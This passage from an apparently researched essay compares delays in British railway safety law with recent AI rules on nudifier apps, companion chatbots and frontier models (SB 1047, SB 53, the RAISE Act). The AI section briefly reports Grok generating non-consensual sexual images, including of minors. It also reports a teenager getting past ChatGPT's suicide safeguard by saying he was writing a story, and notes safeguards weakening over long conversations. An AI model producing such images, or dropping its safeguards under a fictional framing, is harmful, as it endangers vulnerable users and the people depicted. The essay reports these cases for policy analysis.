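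Davies recommended installing TPWS everywhere as soon as possible, and ATP on high-speed lines as engineers upgraded them. The Independent reported that victims' families called TPWS "second-rate" and wanted the better systems immediately.

The railways finished installing TPWS at about the time the law required. Evans dates the work to 2002 and 2003, while the signalling website puts its completion in 2004. The whole network had TPWS less than five years after the mandate, whereas AWS was still missing from most of the Southern Region nineteen years after the minister approved it.

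| | ATP | TPWS |
|---|---|---|
| First working use | by 1986 on the Continent, early 1990s in Britain | after March 1995 |
| First official recommendation | 1986 | 1998, for Watford |
| Mandate | 1999, where reasonably practicable | 1999 |
| General use | not by 2026 | 2003 or 2004 |

By these dates, it took thirteen years to get a qualified mandate for ATP and only one year for TPWS. But 77 years before the Regulations, the 1922 committee had already recommended stopping trains automatically at red signals.

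### The effect on risk

In the ten years to the end of 2003, four fatal collisions followed a driver's passing a red signal, at Cowden in Kent in 1994 and then at Watford, Southall and Ladbroke Grove. Evans found that there had been no fatal accident of the kind ATP prevents between the installation of TPWS and early 2012. If such accidents had continued at the old rate of 0.4 a year, the chance of eight years without one would have been about 4 per cent:

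e^(−0.4 × 8) ≈ 0.04

Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. Better management of drivers may have contributed, but by later estimates, TPWS removed about 85 per cent of the risk from passing red signals on the main lines. The industry's estimate of the remaining risk, according to the magazine RAIL, is 0.55 deaths a year, or about one fatal accident every seven years.

### The European system

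Lord Cullen and Professor Uff, who led the inquiries into Ladbroke Grove and Southall, held a joint inquiry into train protection and reported on 29 March 2001. They endorsed TPWS as a stopgap but wanted Britain to replace it with the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), a common standard that includes full ATP. According to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*, they asked for regulations requiring ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h (100 mph). Liability Risk and Insurance's *Improved braking delayed* reports that they also recommended automatic braking on all high-speed trains by 2010.

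The railway industry replied in April 2002 that this was too fast. The simplest version of ERTMS, level 1, uses beacons and works alongside existing signals. The Commission for Integrated Transport, an official advisory body, argued that level 1 would reduce the number of trains a busy line could carry and push passengers on to the roads, where more of them would die. Woodland's modelling supports the claim about capacity. He found that adding ATP to ordinary signals would cut capacity significantly, whereas signalling inside the cab could raise it by up to 15 per cent on main lines. The more advanced level 2, which sends instructions to the cab by radio, was not expected before 2008.

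The second half of the argument is less certain. Evans and a colleague later studied what would happen if a safety system like ATP raised fares and some passengers switched to cars, and found that the overall effect on safety would be small. But they studied fares rather than crowded lines, so their finding does not settle the question.

The industry also put the cost of the faster timetable at £75 million per life saved, as Riddington and colleagues report. The figure is so high largely because TPWS had already removed most of the risk. If TPWS prevents 80 per cent of the harm, only a fifth of the benefits in the 1994 analysis are left for ATP:

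(£482m − £6.4m) ÷ (£5m ÷ £0.784m) ≈ £75 million

The two estimates match exactly only by coincidence, because they cover different systems, but a cheap device that works reasonably well does make a better one much harder to justify. HSE's *Train Protection*, a review of the industry's economic case, found many weaknesses in that case but agreed that the inquiry's timetable was inappropriate. The government did not impose the timetable.

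| Target | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hidden: ATP on a large part of the network by 1996 or 1997 | Only a few lines have it |
| Joint inquiry: ATP on all routes above 160 km/h by 2008 | ATP on all routes is still a plan |
| TPWS to be a temporary measure until 2009 at the latest | Still the main protection, with many more years expected |

ERTMS is in use on the Cambrian lines in Wales, where engineers added it to an existing railway, and on the Thameslink line through central London, which introduced automatic driving in 2018. Evans reports that in 2009 ATP covered 4 per cent of track in the United Kingdom, 47 per cent in France, 90 per cent in Germany and 99 per cent in the Netherlands. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates rail safety, nonetheless counts all 28 of the inquiries' recommendations on train protection as closed or addressed.

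Full ATP can apply the brakes, but a train can still slide too far on slippery rails. In October 2024 a passenger died when two trains collided near Talerddig on the Cambrian line, after one had slid past the place where it should have stopped.

### Door locks

The 1999 Regulations also dealt with the carriages. All thirty-two coaches in the Clapham collision were Mark I, a 1950s design with hinged doors that passengers opened by hand. The Regulations restricted Mark I trains from 2003. From 2005 they banned hinged doors unless the crew could lock them all from one place, so that nobody could open one while the train was moving. Operators could apply for exemptions.

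West Coast Railways, which runs steam excursions in the Scottish Highlands with old carriages, relied on such exemptions for years. When ORR refused to continue them, the company went to the High Court in 2023, arguing that stewards at the doors kept its passengers safe and that central locking would cost too much. The court dismissed the claim in December, nearly nineteen years after the ban took effect.

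## What governed the delay between a known fix and a mandate

British law required railways already in service to install safety equipment on three main occasions, in 1889, 1911 and 1999. The table compares the delay before each. "Or earlier" marks a date that an older document could push back, which would lengthen the delay, and a question mark marks a date that is little better than a guess.

| Measure | First working use | First official recommendation | Mandate | General use | Years, first use to mandate | Years, recommendation to mandate |
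|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block system | 1844 to about 1850 | 1856 or earlier | 1889 | after 1890 | 39 to 45 | 33 or more |
| Interlocking | 1852 | 1861 or earlier | 1889 | after 1890 | 37 | 28 or more |
| Automatic continuous brake | 1872 | 1874 | 1889 | 1892 or later | 17 | 15 |
| Worker protection (brake levers on both sides of wagons) | by 1906 (?) | 1900 | 1911 | after 1939 | 5 or more (?) | 11 |
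| AWS and its forerunners | 1906 | 1922 or earlier | none before 1999 | after 1975 | no mandate in 93 | no mandate in 77 |
| Train protection: ATP | by 1986, abroad | 1986 | 1999, where reasonably practicable | not by 2026 | 13 or more | 13 |
| Train protection: TPWS | after March 1995 | 1998 | 1999 | 2003 or 2004 | 4 or less | 1 |

The figures are not fully independent. The first three measures became compulsory under the same section of the same Act, so the delay for block working was eighteen years longer than for the automatic brake only because inspectors began asking for it eighteen years earlier. The figure for TPWS depends on which recommendation one counts from. Officials recommended TPWS in 1998, but Major Pringle, an inspector, had already called for some form of automatic train stop in his report on a collision at Aisgill in the Pennines, according to The Spectator (1913). Counted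 from that report, the delay is 86 years, although Pringle knew of no satisfactory system at the time.

There are too few separate decisions to choose statistically among eight plausible explanations. We can still check whether each proposed cause was present when delays were long and absent when they were short. The ratings below are judgements of how much each cause contributed to the delay, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

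| Explanation | Block system and interlocking | Continuous brakes | Worker protection | AWS | ATP and TPWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of legal power | Strong | Strong | Strong until 1900, then none | Strong until 1947, then weak | Moderate |
| Cost, and who bore it | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Decisive for ATP, weak for TPWS |
| Organised opposition | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Weak |
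| Disagreement over design | Weak | Strong until 1877 | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Belief in company responsibility | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Lack of parliamentary time | Strong in 1888–89 only | Strong in 1888–89 only | Moderate | None | None |
| Victims with little influence | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Lack of a big enough disaster | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | None | Moderate |

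### Legal power

Until 1889 the Board of Trade could not order a change on a line that was already open, which accounts well for the gap of about thirty years between new lines and old ones. The same contrast appeared in December 1915, when an MP asked for an order that all new carriages be fireproof. According to Hansard (1915), the President of the Board replied that he could not make such an order for ordinary railways. On underground electric railways, where the Board had to approve the rolling stock, the woodwork already had to be non-inflammable.

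Parliament could have granted the missing power in any session, but for decades ministers did not ask for it. They also did not always use the powers they had. The Board took eleven years to make its brake-lever rule under the Act of 1900, and in 1952 the minister declined to direct the nationalised railways to install train control. In June 1930 the Minister of Transport, Herbert Morrison, told MPs that he did not think he ought to use "immediate coercive powers" against the companies over gas lighting in carriages. When a member asked whether he had any powers over new carriages, Morrison said he thought there were some but could not say what they were without notice (Hansard, 1930).

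Existing legal powers let ministers act quickly, without a new Act, when they wanted to. For example, the wind standard for bridges came about a year after the court's report on the Tay Bridge, and the 1999 Regulations came seventeen months after ministers asked for proposals.

### Cost, and who gained from it

The delay depended less on what a measure cost than on whether the people who paid for it also gained from it. Interlocking and block instruments would have added about 0.6 per cent to what the companies had spent on their lines, but took about thirty years to become mandatory. TPWS cost £550 million, more than five times its estimated benefits, and became mandatory after one year.

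American railways are a clear example of this, because no federal law required the block system there. In 1906 Congress told the federal regulator to find out how far the system had spread. The Interstate Commerce Commission (1907) counted 48,743 miles under the block system, a little over a fifth of the country's network. The system had been in use in America since 1863 or 1864, when a line between Philadelphia and Trenton adopted it after a night collision between trains carrying soldiers back from the Civil War. The Commission wrote that, up to 1890, recommendations by forward-looking railwaymen had little influence on general practice.

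The equipment cost very little. A company could begin with one more telegraph wire, at about $30 a mile, and a signal costing $75 or less at each station. The main expense was wages, since American stations were far apart and many of the small ones closed at night. Building separate signal cabins every three miles would cost nearly $17,000 for 100 miles of line, and running them would cost $40,000 to $50,000 a year. But one railway gave the work to its existing telegraph operators and paid less than 5 per cent extra in wages.

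Most companies installed block signals where traffic was so dense that they needed to run trains closer together. Some acted after paying heavy damages for collisions, and a few because they saw the value of the principle early. The Commission noted that some managers had waited for statistics to justify the expense, and adopted the system only after a collision caused casualties. It also explained that a company's own experience was a poor guide, because an incompetent signalman might work for years without causing a collision. The faulty method at Clayton Tunnel had likewise lasted eight or nine years.

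British companies had block working on 93 per cent of their double-track lines by 1887, two years before the law required it. Inspectors' reports and annual returns may explain some of this, but British railways also had busier lines, closer stations and lower-paid signalmen than American ones. The Commission thought it impossible to separate the causes even within America, and it advised Congress to make block working compulsory in stages on all but the quietest passenger lines.

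The same reasoning applies to several British cases. The Great Western's warning device saved the wages of fogsignalmen, and track circuits let a company run more trains, so companies bought both without a mandate. Automatic couplers would have saved shunters' lives, but the cost would have fallen largely on collieries that did not employ the shunters, and Britain never required the couplers.

### Steam boilers and organised opposition

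Wagon owners defeated the coupling clauses of 1889 and 1899, and railway companies and coal freighters held up the brake-lever rule for years. Organised opposition therefore explains much of the delay in protecting workers, but little of the delay to the Automatic Warning System (AWS) after 1948. By then the railways had a single public owner that had accepted the principle, yet it did not get a design approved until 1956.

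Opponents of regulation could delay it by offering something useful in its place, as they did with steam boilers. As mills and workshops turned to high-pressure steam, boilers burst more often. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* attributes 209 deaths to the explosions recorded in the 1840s and 710 to those of the 1860s. From 1863 to 1868, boilers killed 390 people on land, while 244 railway passengers died.

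In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester whose inspectors examined members' boilers for thirty shillings a year each. He wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Of the 635 steam users he invited, 271 joined. Insurance companies soon began to offer inspection along with a policy.

The private inspectors had a good safety record with the boilers they examined, but they could not inspect a boiler unless its owner agreed. In 1870 they covered fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 boilers, and those probably belonged to the more careful firms. If an insurer's inspector condemned a boiler, the company could only refuse to renew the policy. Some owners kept such boilers at work, occasionally with disastrous results. Others would not stop production long enough for a proper examination.

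Private members introduced bills for government inspection in 1869 and 1870, but neither was debated. Directors of one insurance company had travelled to London to lobby MPs. A select committee then considered the question, chaired by a member of the Manchester association's committee. In 1871 it advised against compulsory inspection, partly on the grounds that it would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. Parliament did not legislate until 1882, when it gave the Board of Trade power to inquire into explosions but did not make inspection compulsory. Bartrip concludes that Fairbairn's scheme almost certainly delayed government intervention.

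The owners had some evidence on their side, since boiler deaths fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 40 in 1881, although the country was using many more boilers. Stronger steel and better riveting probably helped, and private inspection may have. Government responsibility for boilers was also disputed. In the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that the other should deal with them, and because every industry used boilers, no single trade union took up the issue. Railways, by contrast, had been overseen by one department and its inspectors since 1840.

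### Design, doctrine and parliamentary time

Disagreement over the best design held up couplers, brakes and AWS. It does not explain the wait for block working and interlocking, because the inspectors were already specifying such equipment for new lines. Parliament could also legislate without choosing a design, as it did in the 1889 Act by listing what a brake had to do. Hansard records that the Irish member Mr Molloy still thought the clause too narrow when the bill was debated, and wanted the Board to have the power to make rules covering future inventions.

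The belief that responsibility for safety should rest with the companies alone was strongest from the 1850s to the 1870s, when Milner Gibson, Bury and Sandon all relied on it, as did the boiler committee in 1871. It explains much of the reluctance to ask for powers in those years. The main change between Sandon's speech of 1879 and Hicks Beach's promise of a law in 1888 was that returns and accident reports showed which companies were not using their freedom well, though nobody had refuted the doctrine. By the 1990s cost-benefit analysis had replaced it as the official reason for not requiring a measure.

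Lack of parliamentary time was a real obstacle, but only at the end. Hicks Beach promised legislation in May 1888 and it passed in August 1889, so the crowded timetable accounted for about fifteen months of the thirty-three-year delay. In July 1889, according to Hansard, Francis Channing asked whether the government would take the bill at an hour when "individual obstructors" could not defeat it. Ministers did not need parliamentary time to make the brake-lever rule or to direct the nationalised railways to fit AWS.

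### Who died, and how many

Far more railway workers died than passengers, but the law protected workers later and less well. The American railroad commissioner Charles Francis Adams offered a reason in *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879). People are careless of human life, he wrote, so long as the ways of losing it are "customary and not unduly obtrusive on the sight and nerves". Typhoid and bad sewers killed far more people than trains did, yet sanitary reform came very slowly.

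Adams thought railway disasters, unlike others, led to improvements. He believed that public opinion and the courts held the companies strictly to account, that inventors studied the causes and devised new appliances, and that after each "horror" the whole world travelled "with an appreciable increase of safety". If he was right, the worst accidents should have led to the firmest rules.

| Accident | Deaths | Legal requirement that followed |
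|---|---|---|
| Clayton Tunnel, 1861 | 23 | None |
| Tay Bridge, 1879 | 74 or 75 | Wind standard for new bridges, 1881 |
| Penistone, 1884 | 24 | None |
| Armagh, 1889 | 80 | Act of 1889, after 79 days |
| Quintinshill, 1915 | about 226 | None |
| Harrow, 1952 | 112 | None |
| Lewisham, 1957 | 90 | None |
| Watford, 1996, and Southall, 1997 | 8 | Regulations of 1999 |

The three deadliest accidents led to no new legal requirement. The Act of 1900 did not follow a disaster, because the Royal Commission based its work on the number of people killed one at a time each year. The Harrow accident did lead British Railways to order equipment faster, so a disaster could change what a railway did without changing the law.

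### Quintinshill

Quintinshill was a signal box near Gretna, just north of the English border. On the morning of 22 May 1915 one of its signalmen, Meakin, moved a local train on to the opposite main line so that a late express from Carlisle could pass. He and his colleague Tinsley were changing shifts half an hour late, by private arrangement, and Tinsley had just arrived on the local train. While Tinsley copied Meakin's notes into the register, to make it look as though he had been there since six o'clock, both men forgot about the train outside.

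According to the National Archives' *The Centenary of the Quintinshill Rail Disaster* (2015), a troop train carrying about 500 soldiers of the Royal Scots hit the local train head-on at 6.49, and the express ran into the wreckage a minute later. Coal from the engines, gas from the carriage lighting and broken woodwork fed a fire that was still burning the next day.

*The Quintinshill Disaster and Britain's Railways During the First World War* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives the number of dead as 226, but nobody knows the exact figure because the fire destroyed the battalion's roll. The Engineer's *May 1915 the Gretna rail disaster* reprints the magazine's comment that the accident had killed as many people as all railway accidents in the United Kingdom in the previous ten years. The magazine can only have meant train accidents, since more than 400 railway workers died in 1913 alone.

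Signalmen had often made the same mistake. The Railway Gazette counted 30 cases between July 1896 and December 1908 in which a signalman forgot a vehicle on the line and cleared his signals for another train. The usual safeguard was a collar that the signalman slipped over the signal lever as a reminder, but Meakin had not used it. A track circuit would have detected the train without relying on anyone's memory. According to the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American railway had introduced track circuits in 1879. After the accident, the railwaymen's union blamed the Caledonian Railway for not having them at Quintinshill.

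The official inquiry into Quintinshill, under Lieutenant Colonel Druitt, blamed the two signalmen's lack of discipline. A court in Edinburgh sentenced Tinsley to three years in prison and Meakin to eighteen months, and both were free after a year. Juries acquitted the men tried after Armagh, Lewisham and Watford. RAIL's *Quintinshill* concludes that "very little improved as a result" of the accident, since the lever collars and the rules for protecting a stopped train already existed.

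Parliament passed no Act. The country was at war, a German submarine had sunk the liner Lusitania two weeks earlier, killing 1,198 people, and the government was about to fall. According to Wilkinson, the national newspapers soon stopped covering the story, except for the inquiry and the trial, possibly because of censorship. The accident could also be explained entirely by the signalmen's guilt, without involving the company's equipment.

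### Gas lamps and wooden coaches

Druitt also recommended electric light, and coaches built of steel as far as possible. Neither idea was new. The Great Western had an electrically lit train for ordinary passengers by 1900, according to *Let there be (electric) light*, an article by the railway museum supporters' group NRM Friends. In 1910 twelve people died at Hawes Junction, near Aisgill, after a collision set fire to gas-lit carriages, and in February 1911 the Board of Trade suggested that the companies change to electricity as soon as possible.

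In 1912 fifteen people died in a derailment and fire at Ditton in Lancashire, and the official report again recommended electricity for all companies (Evening Star, *A Railway Disaster*, 1912). The next year sixteen people died at Aisgill, and Pringle repeated the advice. The Midland Railway, which ran the line through Aisgill, had set aside £100,000 to carry out other recommendations after the earlier fire on that line at Hawes Junction. Its manager said that a careful study of accident statistics had convinced the board that it would be "premature" to change its policy on gas (The Spectator, 1913).

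After Quintinshill the Board asked the companies to replace gas lighting faster, and they replied that the war had left them short of labour and materials (Hansard, 1916). In 1928 a train caught fire after a collision at Charfield in Gloucestershire, and MPs pressed the minister to enforce what one of them called "repeated recommendations" (Hansard, 1928). He had already told the House that the risks of gas did not warrant "absolute prohibition" (Hansard, 1928).

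| End of year | Share of coaches lit by gas |
|---|---|
| 1928 | 47% |
| 1929 | 44% |
| 1935 | 24% |
| 1937 | 15% |

The figures for 1928 and 1929 include some vehicles that did not carry passengers, unlike the later figures from Hansard (1938). Cost was a major reason for the slow start. In 1930 the London Midland and Scottish obtained a public grant towards converting 1,250 coaches at an estimated £287,500, or £230 each, according to Hansard (1930). At that price, converting the 21,981 gas-lit passenger vehicles then in use would have cost about £5.1 million. Because of the expense, the government refused to make conversion a condition of its other grants to the companies. Some coaches still had gas lamps in the early 1950s, about forty years after the Board's first letter, and no law had ever banned them from ordinary railways.

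It is uncertain how many soldiers electric light would have saved at Quintinshill. The President of the Board said that, judging by the report, the fire did not seem to have caused the worst loss of life, but the National Archives repeats the belief that the fire killed more people than the collision. Even without the gas, coal and wood would have burned.

The advice on coaches was less consistent. According to the Wanganui Herald's *Railway Disasters* (1911), the 1911 report on Hawes Junction discouraged steel carriages because they would increase the risk of injury. In 1913 Pringle wanted the companies to withdraw carriages with wooden underframes, and in 1915 Druitt recommended steel. Some of the main companies were following his advice by the end of that year, but the Board could not make the others do so. British Railways adopted a steel-bodied coach, the Mark I, as its standard only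 in the 1950s, and the 1999 Regulations restricted it as too dangerous.

### Two theories of reform

The historian Oliver MacDonagh proposed in 1958 that Victorian government grew by a process that needed almost no planning. In his model, which he drew from the laws that protected emigrants on ships, the public discovers an evil that it finds intolerable, and Parliament passes a law against it. The law fails in practice, so the government appoints officers to enforce it. The officers then report further evils and the need for further powers.

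Railway law up to 1900 fits the later steps fairly well. Parliament appointed inspectors in 1840, extended their powers in 1842 and 1871, and based the 1889 Act on what they had been recommending for thirty years. But the process was not automatic, since Tyler, the most persistent of the inspectors, doubted that compulsion was wise, and several Presidents of the Board argued against giving their own department more power. The model also doesn't explain why regulation stopped short of requiring AWS when the inspectors had decades of evidence.

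Bartrip tested the model's first step on boilers and found that hundreds of deaths a decade did not provoke a law. As the historian Jenifer Hart had pointed out, defending the model by saying that such deaths were not yet intolerable would make it untestable, because any evil that people put up with would then be tolerable by definition.

The American political scientist Thomas Birkland gave disasters a more limited role. He used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. Such an event moves a problem up the political agenda, but whether the law then changes depends largely on whether organised groups already have a proposal.

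The theory fits Armagh closely. Channing had been campaigning for years, the 1877 circular supplied the wording on brakes, and the minister had promised a bill. It also fits the workers' deaths, which happened one at a time and drew little attention. Quintinshill met every part of the definition but changed no law, which the theory allows because attention does not guarantee action. Harrow is harder to explain, because Parliament and the press were paying attention, the inspectors had a proposal and the minister had the power to act, but he thought persuading the railway's public owner was enough.

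Adams was right that British passenger travel would become much safer in the long run, but his own book is evidence that the improvement was slower than he claimed. In the preface he named four safety appliances, among them the Westinghouse brake, interlocking and electric signals, which he said were either already introduced or "now struggling for American recognition". He had spent ten years as a commissioner using accident reports to bring them into more general use, and he hoped the book would hasten their adoption. He also described a collision in fog at Rainhill, near Liverpool, in 1832, in which one train ran into the back of another at a station and one passenger died. He called it almost an exact parallel, apart from the number of deaths, to the disaster at Revere in Massachusetts, which he had investigated in 1871, thirty-nine years later.

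### The case for waiting

Those who resisted early mandates had reasonable arguments. Many devices were faulty when officials first recommended them. A law based on the Board's 1858 circular would have come too early for the automatic brake, and any hasty law could have spread the non-automatic kind used at Armagh. Parliament's early Act on communication between passengers and crew, passed in 1868, had no practical effect.

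Waiting also gave railways more choice of brakes. According to Hansard, one or two met the Board's five conditions in 1877, and several did by 1889. But 24 people died at Penistone and 80 at Armagh on trains whose brakes the Board had condemned in 1877. A law that set the five conditions in 1877 and gave railways several years to comply would have kept most of the benefit of waiting, because makers would have had a reason to compete to meet the conditions.

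The companies adopted most of the safety measures without a mandate. The London, Brighton and South Coast Railway had refused to extend its safeguards after the Clayton Tunnel accident, but by 1889 Channing was praising its "admirable safety arrangements" in the Commons, and the company had published a return of the serious accidents that its automatic brakes had prevented. A mandate in the 1860s might have brought this change sooner.

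However, voluntary adoption left predictable gaps. By January 1929 about 99 per cent of the vehicles on the London Midland and Scottish company's expresses to Scotland had electric light (Hansard, 1929), while nearly half of all British coaches still had gas. Companies that adopted one safety measure early could also be slow with another. The Great Western was far ahead of the other companies on automatic warnings, but 89 per cent of its coaches had gas lamps in 1913 and 67 per cent still did in 1928.

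The hardest objection to answer is that the measures studied were chosen in hindsight, because they succeeded. We now know that block working, interlocking and automatic brakes worked, but a railway director in 1860 had to choose among many proposals, some of them useless. The Royal Commission on railway workers later faced a similar problem with 187 coupler patents.

One way to reduce this bias is to look at everything an inspector recommended in a single report, before anyone knew how it would turn out. The Spectator's account of Pringle's report on Aisgill lists five main recommendations: an automatic train stop, signal-box levers to place warning explosives on the rail, coloured flares for guards, electric light, and the withdrawal of carriages with wooden underframes. At least three of these later became normal practice across the country, and none of the five looks foolish now. One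 report is a small sample, and the 1911 advice against steel carriages shows that inspectors could be wrong. But another inspector corrected that mistake four years later, whereas electric light, which Pringle was right to recommend, took about forty years to reach every coach.

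## Three sets of AI rules measured the same way

Governments have made rules for AI much faster than Parliament made them for railways. In the three cases below, a law followed the first official call for the measure within about a year and a half, whereas the measures in the 1889 Act took fifteen years or more. But some of the AI laws require much less. California's law on the most capable models requires large developers to publish their precautions but does not specify what these must be, which makes it closer to the railway returns of 1873 than to the Act of 1889. As in the railway tables, each mandate is dated from the day the law was made, though the duty may start months or years later.

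### Sexual images of real people

Nudifiers, apps that use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, have existed since at least 2019. The EU banned them only after a much larger product, the chatbot Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual images of people who had not consented. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the ban as a response to the global outrage in 2026. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that updates to Grok's image-editing tools had opened a loophole, and that the images often showed women and minors.

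Other developers already had safeguards against this. When OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it had removed most explicit pictures from the training data, and it filtered both users' requests and the photographs they uploaded. Users keep finding wordings that get past such filters. Still, the Grok affair resembles the Penistone runaways more than an accident that revealed a new danger, because the company at Penistone had not fitted a kind of brake that others were using.

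The ban on nudifiers became law as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed this package in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Members of the European Parliament proposed adding the ban in March 2026, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to the Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the package was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

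The Parliament's proposal became signed law in about four months. The rest of the package probably helped, because many companies wanted the delays it contained. In 1889, by contrast, the coupling clauses nearly caused Hicks Beach's whole bill to fail.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

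An ordinary image generator also falls under the ban if its provider sells it without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures. The law therefore requires a result and leaves the method to the developer, much as the 1889 Act listed what a brake had to do without naming a maker.

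NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still access nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is too short to judge a law, and the railways had more than four years to install TPWS. But the operators of such sites may be harder for regulators to reach than railway companies were, because the Board of Trade knew which companies it was dealing with and they could not move their track abroad.

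### The duties that the same law postponed

The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties are the part of the Act most like the Board of Trade's opening inspections, because a provider must meet them before putting a system on the market. They cover AI used in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management.

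The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published a sixteen-month postponement, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Parliament had proposed both dates in March, and the final law kept them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The duties were postponed because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the arrival of standards and other guidance, but the Parliament preferred fixed dates, so that companies would know when the duties would apply. The railway record supports the Parliament's choice. The 1922 committee on train control advised companies to agree on a standard first and set no deadline, and most main lines still had no warning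 devices thirty years later. Fixed dates can slip too, as the American deadlines for couplers and train control did.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, that August. OpenAI has denied causing his death.

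The simplest remedy is to give a person in distress the number of a crisis line. In 2010 Google began showing one above the results of searches about suicide, and ChatGPT also referred users to crisis lines. According to the Raines' complaint, it did so with their son, but he found he could get past the safeguard by saying he was writing a story. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A user can also ignore a referral, just as a train driver could cancel the warning horn in the cab and then ignore it.

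New York passed a law on companion chatbots in May 2025, a little over fourteen months after Sewell Setzer's death, and it took effect that November. California's Senate Bill 243 followed in October 2025 and has applied since January 2026. Both laws require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. California also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Neither law sets a standard for how reliably a chatbot must detect distress, or for how well its safeguards must work after weeks of conversation. It is also less clear how far these laws apply to a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

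Neither law requires a company to report a death. From July 2027 the California law, as signed, requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure would not show which conversations ended badly, or why. Families and their lawyers have done most of the investigating, using the chat records of those who died.

A court can hear witnesses on oath, as the Board of Trade's formal investigations could after 1871. But a lawsuit may take years, and if the parties settle, the public may never see the evidence.

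### The veto of SB 1047

The third case concerns catastrophic risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over an AI system. The laws on these risks came before any such catastrophe.

California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required developers of the largest models to determine whether their products could lead to mass death or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way to shut a model down, and undergo yearly outside audits. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

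Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and called for proactive guardrails. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used to train them, so it could miss a small but dangerous model and give the public a false sense of security. It also applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted any Californian approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

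The objection about size was reasonable, but it is hard to demand evidence while refusing to wait for a catastrophe. Before a catastrophe, the evidence can come only from tests, near misses and comparisons with other technologies, and anyone who dislikes a bill can call that evidence incomplete. Milner Gibson had resisted legislation after Clayton Tunnel on similar grounds. Newsom moved much faster, though. He convened a group of experts and signed a narrower law exactly one year after the veto.

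### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties

That law is SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

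The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

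*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53's approach. It argues that a law made too early may entrench policies that do not work, while one made too late leaves people exposed, so SB 53 first makes companies produce evidence on which later laws can be based. Parliament had much the same idea when it required signalling returns in 1873, but it took sixteen years to act on them.

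New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but has a stronger regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Developers must register with the office and pay fees towards its costs, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains.

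The office could therefore go beyond disclosure and require specific safety measures without a new Act, a power the Board of Trade lacked over existing lines before 1889. Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office is still very small, and had only its first full-time employee in September. In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

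Illinois has passed a similar law, but the federal government has none and has opposed the states' attempts to legislate, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

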